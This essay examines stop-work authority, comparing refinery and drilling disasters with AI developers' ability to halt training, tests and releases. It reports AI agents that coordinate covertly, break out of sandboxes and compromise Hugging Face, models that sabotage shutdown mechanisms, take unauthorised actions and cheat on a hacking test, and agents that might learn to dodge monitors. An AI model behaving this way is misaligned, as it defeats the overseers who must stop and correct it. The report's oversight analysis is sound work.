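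The study covered only ten operators at one utility, and Havinga and colleagues counted a job as a stop whenever a crew didn't finish it as planned. Few of these stops resembled the confrontation that Richmond's workers avoided. Still, the stops suggest that people stop more readily when they can pass the job to someone better equipped to do it. An engineer at an AI developer may be more willing to stop if they can send a worrying test result to a team with the time and skill to examine it than if they can only declare the project unsafe.

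Companies often respond to workers' silence by training them to speak up. According to Havinga and colleagues, assertiveness training has made people more willing to challenge their superiors in exercises, but researchers haven't found that broader aviation courses on teamwork improve safety. The United Steelworkers union argues instead that groups of workers use the power more effectively than individuals, and that employers are much less likely to retaliate against a group. Training also can't fix one of the reasons the union gives for workers holding back, which is that they have reported hazards before and management has done nothing.

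A serious concern may never reach anyone who can act on it. In the National Academies' *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018), a chapter from a workshop on offshore safety, Chris Beckett, a former chief executive of Pacific Drilling, warned that people filter information before it reaches the "corner office". He wanted anyone offshore to be able to reach a person who could walk in and tell the chief executive what was happening. At the same workshop, Donald Holmstrom, a former official of the Chemical Safety Board, cited a review from just before the Deepwater Horizon blowout in which only 46.3% of participants felt able to report their own risky mistakes without fear of reprisal.

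Even a very simple stop power can go unused. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of a station escalator in Massachusetts in February 2026, with his shirt tightening around his throat. There was a marked stop button beside him, and the riders needed no expertise or permission to press it and had no employer to fear. People walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. This was an extreme case, and Perez also cites research in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts.

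### The case for the power

People do sometimes stop work that could lead to a major accident. Jeff Lehrmann, the Chevron executive who told Canada's parliament about the crane operator, also mentioned a stop involving the well's blowout preventer, the equipment on the seabed that can seal a well if pressure gets out of control. This is the closest of his examples to a process safety hazard. The House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2011) contains only one sentence about it, so it is unclear who stopped the work and whether anything was wrong. When a committee member asked if the well's more than 400 stops had been drills, Lehrmann replied that they were real and that crews had stopped the work, reassessed it and started again.

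Lehrmann also pointed out that Chevron had finished the well without anyone losing working time to an injury, but this is weak evidence about the risk of a blowout. Holmstrom stressed at the National Academies workshop that a company with few injuries can still have a major accident, because slips and falls have different causes from explosions. Four hundred stops over unclear instructions and badly placed loads may have prevented many injuries without making a blowout any less likely.

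Safety managers also disagree about whether frequent stops are a good sign. Lehrmann offered the 400 as proof that the policy worked. Eric Bertolet, safety manager at a group of contractors, told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, that a company that uses the power all the time has "bigger safety problems to deal with". Both could be right, because a stop over a confusing instruction shows both that a worker felt able to ask and that someone wrote a confusing instruction. An AI developer should therefore record what people stopped and why, since it can learn very little from the total.

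The evidence also overrepresents cases in which nobody stopped the work. The Chemical Safety Board can spend years investigating a refinery fire, but when a stop prevents one, there is nothing to investigate and often no way to be sure that a fire would have happened. The United Steelworkers acknowledge that there are few studies of stop-work programmes in the United States. Nobody can tell from this record how many major accidents the power has prevented, and it would be wrong to conclude from Richmond and Tosco that it has prevented none.

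The union says in its guide that stopping work should never be the main way to deal with a hazard, but that it may save lives when other protections fail. A worker who faces a badly supported trench, or a unit that might explode, can't wait for the company to improve its planning. This seems right. At Richmond, one firm stop at 4:30 might have prevented the fire, though better steel or a better inspection would have been more reliable.

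### Deciding in advance when to stop

Safety engineers rank protections in a hierarchy of controls. In the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's version, the best option is an inherently safer design, which removes or permanently reduces the hazard. Next come passive safeguards, design features that work without being activated, and then active safeguards, which detect a problem and respond automatically. Procedures rank below these and include training, inspections and protective equipment. The Board puts stop-work authority lower still because it isn't a formal procedure and works only if a particular person notices the danger, understands it and is willing to act.

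At Richmond the safer design would have been a pipe made of steel with 9% chromium, which corrodes about nine times more slowly than the steel the refinery used. It also corrodes more evenly, so measurements at a few points would have represented the whole pipe fairly well. With the cheaper steel, the refinery depended on inspectors to find the thin section and, after they missed it, on someone at the leak being brave enough to stop the job. An AI developer might similarly prefer to exclude instructions for making weapons from a model's training data, rather than rely on an employee to object when the finished model can provide them.

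The Board's main alternative to relying on individuals is to decide beforehand what will trigger a shutdown. Before the fire, Chevron had no procedure for deciding when a leak should shut down a unit, but it wrote one afterwards. Under the new procedure, people who aren't needed must leave the area, and a group of operators, managers, inspectors and engineers meets somewhere safe. The group uses a checklist covering the likely cause of the leak, the pipe's corrosion history, the temperature and pressure, and whether the liquid could catch fire by itself. The procedure also gives examples of when the unit must be shut down. The Board concluded that the procedure would require a shutdown if the Richmond leak happened again.

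With the checklist, a worried employee can ask whether the leak meets the criteria instead of having to persuade a group that it is too dangerous. That question is easier to answer and less personal. The group also has to look for facts, such as the oil's temperature, that the people at Richmond never established. The Board still wanted workers to have the power to stop unsafe work, and had recommended that California strengthen it. But under the state's 2017 refinery rule, most employees can only recommend shutting down a process.

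Evidence from aviation suggests that good criteria aren't enough either. Airlines specify when a landing approach is unstable, for example if the aircraft is too fast or too high near the ground. The pilots must then abandon the landing and climb away, which is called a go-around. They have clear authority to do this, instruments that show them the problem, and training in the manoeuvre. Yet the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation has found that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around.

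Most of the other 97% end in an ordinary landing, which may be part of the problem, because every time a crew breaks the rule and lands safely, the rule seems less necessary. Sociologists call this the normalisation of deviance, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks it also happened at Richmond. In April 2010 a pipe carrying hot jet fuel leaked at the refinery. Operators raised serious concerns, but the unit ran for two more days until the leak got much worse and the refinery shut it down to repair the pipe. People there may have concluded that a unit can safely keep running with a leak.

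An AI developer that releases a model despite a worrying test result, and sees no disaster, could easily learn the same lesson. If it sets criteria in advance for stopping work, it should also check how often people follow them, including when nothing goes wrong. Airlines can do this because aircraft record every approach. A developer would need a similar record of each evaluation that met the criteria and what happened next.

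### Which hazard an AI model resembles

A dangerous AI model is a hidden hazard, more like the pipe at Richmond than a missing harness. The decision to stop would probably also come up much as it did there, when experts and managers discuss a result that worries some of them and that others can explain. What happened at Richmond suggests that people in such a meeting would mostly not use a general permission to stop. Engineers would also have one reason fewer to use it, since a model puts them in no special danger. The firefighters on the scaffold carried on even though they were risking their own lives.

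Some differences between a refinery and an AI developer make it easier to stop work at the AI developer. Shutting down a refinery unit takes hours and can itself be dangerous, but pausing a training run doesn't put workers in physical danger. There may also be days or weeks between a worrying test result and a planned release, so people need not decide whether to stop in an emergency.

Other differences make AI work harder to stop than work on a pipe, especially when it involves agents. Perez points out that an agent stopped in one place may keep running elsewhere, and that a capable system may try to get around the stop. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test found a way to communicate with each other and broke out onto the internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing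 where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. Even with full authority to stop the test, an OpenAI employee would first have needed to know that it had gone wrong.

Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but didn't happen, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for economic and social harms and for false information, and mostly technical means for agents and physical harms. We can learn little from these incidents about models still in training, because they include only harms that became known. But they suggest that giving people authority would help much more with some AI systems than with others.

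The refining industry also understands its hazards far better than AI developers understand theirs. It had known since 1974 that steel with little silicon corrodes faster, and engineers could look up the temperature at which light gas oil ignites, so the Board could say with some confidence which criteria would have shut down the unit. AI developers have only a few years of experience with the most capable models, and new models keep doing things nobody planned for. Criteria fixed in advance are therefore likely to miss more in AI than in a refinery. This strengthens the case for letting people stop work on their own judgement, although the Richmond case gives little reason to expect that they will use that power.

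The power might work better if a developer turned some of these hidden dangers into visible breaches of procedure. Suppose its safety framework requires a particular evaluation before staff begin using a new model, and an engineer notices that staff are already using one that hasn't had it. The engineer only has to see that a colleague skipped a step, and doesn't have to know whether the model is dangerous or argue with the people who understand it best. Richmond's workers were willing to stop colleagues who skipped steps.

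## What a stop would halt at an AI developer, and who can order one today

The unsafe work an engineer at an AI developer wants to stop might be an experiment that began ten minutes ago or a service with hundreds of millions of users. Perez breaks the problem of stopping any machine into four questions: what can technically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. The term "kill switch" covers only the first question. Developers made a lot of progress on switches during 2026, but senior leaders have mostly kept the authority to halt training or a release.

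### Experiments, tests and training runs

The easiest thing to stop is a single experiment. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how this works. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the servers check its permission and refuse. The servers keep a temporary copy of earlier permissions, which causes a delay that OpenAI is trying to shorten. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all research jobs' requests for output.

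Other experiments keep running, because each job has its own identifier. If a stop is a mistake, one researcher loses a few hours' work and can run the experiment again.

Control Room also doesn't need the model's cooperation. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Those scenarios were artificial, and the rate was about 16% in a test with more realistic ones. Either rate is too high for a company to rely on telling the model to stop.

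A test in which the model can reach the internet stops just as quickly, but stopping it doesn't undo what the model has already done. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* mentions cybersecurity tests in which models tried to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into a public software project. Any such accounts or code would remain after the model stopped. Someone would have to cancel the passwords and access keys the model had obtained, warn the owners of affected computers, and preserve the logs so investigators could work out what happened. Most of the people harmed by a late stop are outside the company, which would lose only a test by stopping early.

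The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a supposedly sealed training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) lists an alert that failed to produce the expected stop among OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models offline and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. An employee's power to stop work would matter most when this automatic stop fails.

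Engineers can stop a large training run with little lost work, even though it may occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. They already have to cope with interruptions, because some of those chips will fail. Training consists of a long series of small adjustments to the numbers that make up the model, called weights. At regular intervals the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the other information needed to continue, such as how far the run has got through its data. To restart, engineers load the latest checkpoint. If the software saves one every hour, an abrupt stop loses half an hour of computing on average, while a planned stop loses almost none because the engineers can save first.

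How training can be stopped depends on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training rewards good results, so Control Room can halt a run by refusing the model's output, which loses the attempts in progress. Pre-training doesn't involve such output, so engineers would presumably stop it through the software that manages the chips.

Pausing a training run delays the researchers who need the new model and leaves expensive computers idle, but it doesn't damage the model. Models already in use keep running, and other training runs can continue. The partly trained model still exists as a checkpoint, which someone could copy or steal. If the worry is about what the model can already do, the company must restrict access to its checkpoints as well as stop the training.

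### Models in use

OpenAI took that further step with an internal-only research prototype, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The company deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

Stopping internal use is harder when staff depend on the model. Nolan notes that by June 2026 Anthropic's models were writing most of the code going into the company's own software. Switching off the newest model would slow many teams at once, although they could return to an older one. An agent may also have scheduled tasks or sent instructions to other programs, and Perez points out that a clean stop has to deal with these. If the company's automated monitors use the same model, switching it off everywhere could disable them while other agents are still running,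 so engineers should stop the agents first.

Safety teams may be among those that lose access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after its summer pause, the company moved safety and alignment work (making models behave as their developers intend) to its new, more secure systems first. Until that work moved, a pause meant to make a model safer was also delaying some of the research on how to do so.

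A company can stop a planned release by not opening access, and it can reverse that decision the next day. A delay costs the company revenue and makes customers wait, including any who would have used the model to defend their computers or develop medicines. The company's own staff may still use the model during the delay, so a stop called because a model deceives its users should specify whether it also covers internal use.

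Once customers are using a model, stopping it affects far more people. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, released three days earlier, and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to a report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Restoring access took until 1 July and happened in stages, after Anthropic trained a filter against the method of bypassing safeguards that had worried the government.

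The stop removed a possible danger, but it also took a tool away from people protecting important computer systems. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models. A developer that lets customers download a model can stop offering the download but can't recall the copies they already have.

### Which stops are safe to make abruptly

Perez distinguishes four types of stop. Anyone can generally switch off an escalator safely, but trained operators must shut down a process plant in sequence. On a railway, stopping one train affects the others, so controllers have to coordinate. AI agents combine these difficulties and may also work against being stopped.

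| Activity | How fast it can stop | What the stop costs | What may continue | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment | Seconds | A few hours of one researcher's work | Other experiments | Escalator |
| Test with internet access | Seconds after a decision | The test | Effects on outside computers | Escalator, followed by a clean-up |
| Large training run | Seconds to minutes | Work since the last checkpoint, and time | Other runs and models in use | Escalator |
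| Internal use | Seconds for the model, longer for its tasks | Work by many teams, including safety research | Scheduled tasks and other programs | Process plant |
| Planned release | At once | Revenue and customers' time | Internal use | Escalator |
| Service to customers | Minutes to hours | Customers' work, some of it important | Older models and downloaded copies | Process plant and railway |

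A large training run may be the most expensive item on the list, but checkpoints make it one of the safest to stop. Cost is a reason to keep a stop short or to ask for good evidence, but stopping a run isn't dangerous in the way shutting down a refinery can be.

Stopping internal use or customer services does take several steps in order, but most come after the model stops. An AI developer can usually cut off a model at once, then deal with unfinished tasks, tell the people who relied on it, and decide what is safe to restart. The main exception is a service that someone's safety depends on, because customers may need a warning or a replacement first. A policy could let anyone trigger an immediate first step, such as blocking an agent from the internet, and leave the rest to trained staff, much as the US offshore rule has the person in charge carry out a stop.

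Whoever receives the call must also check who is making it. In one case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop line open to thousands of employees would appeal to an attacker who wanted to switch off a company's defences.

### What stopped AI systems in reported incidents

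Perez studied incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Two language models from different laboratories coded the cases independently, using a protocol he had fixed in advance. They recorded what stopped each system, who stopped it and, if nothing did, whether anything could have.

The 80% figure is rough because both models worked from the same reports, and because judging whether somebody could have stopped a system is partly guesswork. A journalist writing about a deepfake may not mention that a website later removed it, so both models could wrongly conclude that there was no stop. Fixing the protocol in advance did make it harder to adjust the categories to suit the results, and using a second model helps to catch errors specific to the first.

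Perez also found that stops were more likely for more autonomous systems. This may be partly because the autonomous group includes vehicles and robots, whose failures are hard to overlook, while a biased risk score can go unnoticed for years.

The law does little to settle who should act, so for now that depends largely on the developers' own policies. Of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed in the United States, Europe and Asia, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop or when the system may run again.

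### Who may halt training or a release

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the framework, make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether its plans for development and release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, normally receive the decision afterwards. Their approval is necessary only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

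Ordinary staff can give feedback on the risk assessment, and the two decision-makers see it. Staff can still report suspected breaches of the framework, and can now choose who receives the report, but a report doesn't oblige the company to stop work. The procedure also covers only breaches, so an engineer can't use it to report a training run they think is dangerous if the company has followed the framework.

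Anthropic's original 2023 policy was firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that general commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

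Under the old policy, an employee who wanted a stop could ask whether the company had the required safeguards, much as a worker at Richmond can now ask whether a leak meets the refinery's shutdown criteria. Under the new policy, the employee would more likely have to persuade the two people in charge that the risk isn't worth taking.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides the decision among three senior groups. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The company commits not to release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development.

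Perez compared both companies' frameworks with Google DeepMind's and found that none of the three provides for halting a model that is already running. Google DeepMind's framework therefore gives ordinary staff no power to stop a running model, though the finding doesn't establish who there can hold back a release or interrupt training. Perez was writing in October, before OpenAI announced Control Room, but a better switch wouldn't have changed his conclusion unless OpenAI's framework also provided for its use.

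The closest thing to stop-work authority at these companies is an operating rule that OpenAI announced in August. When monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff on the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. They don't have to prove any danger. The group around the leaking pipe at Richmond had no deadline for deciding and no rule for what to do if they were still unsure.

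The rule covers only certain teams and serious alerts, so an engineer with a different worry can't use it. It is also unclear how much the rule leaves to people. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes an automatic pause when the time is up, but OpenAI's own account leaves the pause to the teams. If OpenAI's account is right, the company already trusts some employees to stop work without first persuading its leaders.

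OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Without that documentation, a run could not continue even if nobody had called a stop. The people who wanted to continue would have to make the case for it, and an employee could notice a missing document much more easily than a dangerous model. But OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

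### The pauses of 2026

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from producing output in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems.

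The evidence was the incident itself and early test results for Astra, an upcoming model. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company didn't wait to be certain, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* didn't confirm that the model met the threshold until 1 September. Doubt can be too vague a reason to stop AI work, but this doubt was much easier to act on because it concerned a specific threshold that the company had defined in advance.

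OpenAI's announcement doesn't identify who decided on the pause. Sam Altman, its chief executive, defended the decision publicly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes him as saying that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

Anthropic at first took a different line, arguing on 14 August that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Around the start of September it disclosed that it had suspended some training of unreleased models for several weeks, following two incidents that became public in late July. In one of them, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model had kept believing it was in a simulation despite evidence that it was on the live internet. Nolan's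 report doesn't name the decision-maker or give the exact dates, so some training may already have been on hold when the company said a pause wasn't necessary.

The next stop concerned a release. In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership would normally make such a decision, though it isn't clear from Jain's explanation who made this one. OpenAI never set a new date for that version, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run that same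 month.

Developers can therefore stop large training runs for weeks and abandon a release at short notice, even while competing closely. But the two summer pauses came only after models had broken into outside systems or taken other unauthorised actions. The shelved release is a better precedent for stop-work authority, because the company acted on test results before customers had the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

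Employees may have influenced these decisions without having any authority over them. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. A threat to resign can be powerful, but it works best for people the company would struggle to replace, and it can't immediately stop a particular test.

### What employees asked for in July

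More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI developers signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on or soon after 28 July. The full text, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later and didn't ask any company to stop anything now, although ABC7 and others presented the statement as a call for a slowdown.

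An early count by Andrew Trask, which took workforce sizes from LinkedIn, found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed the statement, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. These small shares are weak evidence of how many employees would support a stop-work policy, since people had only had a day or so to sign and the statement was about something else.

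The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who can already halt training at his own company. He and the others lacked a way to make every developer slow down together. In the statement, they blame competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Stop-work authority wouldn't remove that pressure, because it would bind only the company that adopted it.

Some people in the industry credited the statement with the pauses that followed. It can't explain all of them, because OpenAI began stopping research jobs immediately after the Hugging Face incident, which it had disclosed a week before the statement appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their most important training for weeks without agreeing to do so together, which weakens the objection that a developer can't let employees stop a training run while its rivals carry on. Most stops under a stop-work policy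 would be far shorter than those pauses.

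## What staff would need to see before they could use it

Employees need to notice a reason to stop work before they can stop it, even briefly. Most staff at an AI developer never see the test results that would give them a reason, and showing them the results might not be enough. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, the people running the decisive test misread it. At OpenAI in 2026, several groups of staff each saw part of a problem, but nobody put the parts together in time.

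### A misread test on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the rig's crew was getting ready to leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. BP and its contractor Halliburton had pumped cement to the bottom of the well to keep oil and gas out. To check the seal, BP's well site leaders and staff from Transocean, which ran the rig, carried out a negative pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well and watching for leaks into it.

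The test clearly showed that oil and gas were leaking into the well, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011). BP's well site leaders misinterpreted it, apparently in part because they accepted an implausible explanation from experienced members of the Transocean crew. In the hour before the blowout, the people watching the well missed several more signs. By the time they activated the blowout preventer, oil and gas had already flowed past it, and the explosion that followed killed 11 people.

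The federal rule that lets everyone offshore stop work came three years later, so any such power on the rig would have come from the companies. That power would hardly have mattered at that moment. The well site leaders were running the test themselves and could presumably have refused to accept the result, but they thought the well was sealed, and people don't stop a job they believe has just passed its safety check.

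They also lacked information that might have made them more suspicious. Some of Halliburton's laboratory tests had shown that the cement mix was unstable, but Halliburton doesn't appear to have reviewed the data properly. Transocean hadn't told the crew what it had learned from a similar near miss not long before. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found that all three companies had failed to pass key information to people who could have acted on it. Someone who knew the cement might be unstable would have had good reason to distrust a reassuring explanation for the pressure.

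In *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board identifies evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The Board also uses two episodes as case studies in skills such as communication. The first is a mismatch between the pressures in two of the well's pipes, and the role of the mudlogger, the contractor who watched the well's data. The second is a conversation between a well site leader on the rig and a drilling engineer onshore. The work continued even though the mudlogger had the data and the engineer had some distance from the job.

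Several other people and places also had access to the rig's live data. An AI developer that only opened its evaluation scores to everyone could have the same problem. Many people might see a worrying score, and each might assume someone better qualified had already dealt with it.

### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

OpenAI's staff had more warnings and more time than the rig's crew. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an internal test of hacking ability on a network meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, so readers can follow what its staff knew.

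In late May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages through a shared store of software packages, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. The responders traced it to the hacking test, where agents were using the store to post messages and move through the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

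On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the store. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the loopholes they knew about. When the tests resumed on 7 July, the leaders of the response still didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. On 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, after Hugging Face had announced it and a new alert had led to an investigation.

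*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap, drawing on a UN panel's brief: engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

The decision on 27 June is the one a good stop-work policy should have changed. The responders already knew that the agents were communicating and using the store to get around the network, and OpenAI would have lost one test by stopping. But they don't seem to have connected this with what the other team had seen in May. They may also have seen it as an ordinary security problem that they could contain by closing a loophole. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood even the break-in mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had turned to strategies nobody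 intended because their tasks were so hard.

Besides missing information, staff seem to have had unclear rules about stopping a run. The on-call staff "advised" against a stop, and it isn't clear whether they could have ordered one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Presumably, not everybody knew these things in June.

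OpenAI hasn't been entirely consistent about how much its staff should have noticed. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day that they "should have". The stronger wording seems right for the June alert, since the responders had found the message board and only had to recognise that it was serious. It is less fair to the team in May, which saw a few odd events in a research network full of experiments.

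Staff elsewhere in the company may have recognised similar behaviour. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes another group of OpenAI's agents that took over a public wiki earlier in the year and used it as a message board. Outside researchers infer that OpenAI staff found out and stopped it. If so, somebody at the company understood the behaviour well enough to act, but did so only in that case.

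In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN General Assembly's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the immediate lesson of the Hugging Face incident is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel's graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

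Weak security and an AI agent's bad goals are visible to different people. An engineer who knows the network can notice weak security, such as the single shared credential that many of OpenAI's research jobs used for the package store. An agent's reasons for its actions appear, if at all, in the record of its work, which the engineer may not have permission to open. Under a policy that relies on what engineers can see, staff will therefore be much better at catching weak security than bad goals.

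### Who can see evaluation results

At OpenAI, the people who run the tests see the results, and the Safety Advisory Group needs those results to recommend safeguards. At Anthropic, ordinary staff can comment on the company's risk assessment, so some of them must be able to read at least part of it. Neither arrangement guarantees that an engineer on another team will hear about a worrying result before a release.

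Someone drafting a policy at either company, or at Google DeepMind, should therefore start by listing who can open each kind of result, and when. These access rules would also affect outside evaluators. In September, Anthropic's chief executive promised them permanent "employee-level access", and OpenAI's made the same commitment, so how much evaluators can see would depend on how much employees can see.

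A company has good reasons to keep some results from most of its staff. A record of a successful hacking test may describe a flaw in widely used software, and anyone with the record could exploit that flaw until the software's maker fixes it. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws of this kind. Leaked evaluation scores would also show competitors how far the next model has progressed, though this commercial reason for secrecy is weaker.

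The models are another reason for caution. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 secrets stored in the company's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An agent with that kind of access might also find a memo to staff about which behaviour the company watches for, and learn to avoid that behaviour. The UN panel likewise doubts whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them.

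A developer therefore has to give people a sound reason to stop work without giving everyone the dangerous details.

### Five ways to inform staff

A developer could send summaries to all staff, publish a list of danger signs, set up automatic alerts, give a few representatives full access, or let anyone stop work when a required evaluation is missing or late. Each could fail if information leaks, people or models game the system, or staff misread what they see. The evaluations may also be wrong.

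OpenAI's hacking test is a good example of a doubtful evaluation. The company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no known solution. Many agents looked for the answers elsewhere instead of doing the work. OpenAI's scoring checked whether an agent had the right answer, but not whether it had found the answer in the intended way, so a high score could have come from either hacking skill or cheating.

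Staff would also need to know the conditions of each test. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. An employee might want to stop a reasonably safe release after seeing only the higher rate, or think the model was safe to test without those protections after seeing only the lower one.

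The simplest remedy is to send all staff a short summary after each major evaluation or security alert. If the responders in June had told everyone that agents in a test were leaving each other messages, the team that had seen the same thing in May might have replied. Most readers wouldn't need to judge the model, as long as the summary reached the few who knew something its author didn't.

But the author decides what to include, and on 27 June the author would have been someone who thought the test could continue. Thousands of readers also make a leak likely, so the company would probably remove details, including some that a reader would need to spot a mistake. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to keep records of important decisions, and they suggest a useful limit on secrecy. A company may withhold what a record contains, but never the fact that it exists. A developer could apply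 the same limit to what it withholds from its own staff, who would then at least know that a test had taken place and that somebody had reviewed an alert.

**A list of danger signs.** Offshore crews get a written list of a job's hazards before they start it, and an AI developer could give its staff a similar list. OpenAI is working on a set of triggers for escalating a concern, including attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or test runs, and getting past another company's security. With such a list, the responders in June would only have had to ask whether the message board was unauthorised coordination, which it plainly was.

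OpenAI intends its triggers to determine when staff must escalate a concern. A stop-work policy could also give anyone who sees one of these triggers the right to stop the activity. The list could describe behaviour in general terms and leave out how the company detects it, so a leak would do little harm. Its main weakness is that people write such lists in response to the last incident, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not look like this one. The policy should therefore say that the list gives examples and doesn't exclude other dangers.

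**Automatic alerts** don't depend on someone happening to look. OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' actions and chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company had such monitors before the incident, but they didn't cover the tests in question. It believes its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI had by then used the incident to make its monitors better at catching that kind of behaviour.

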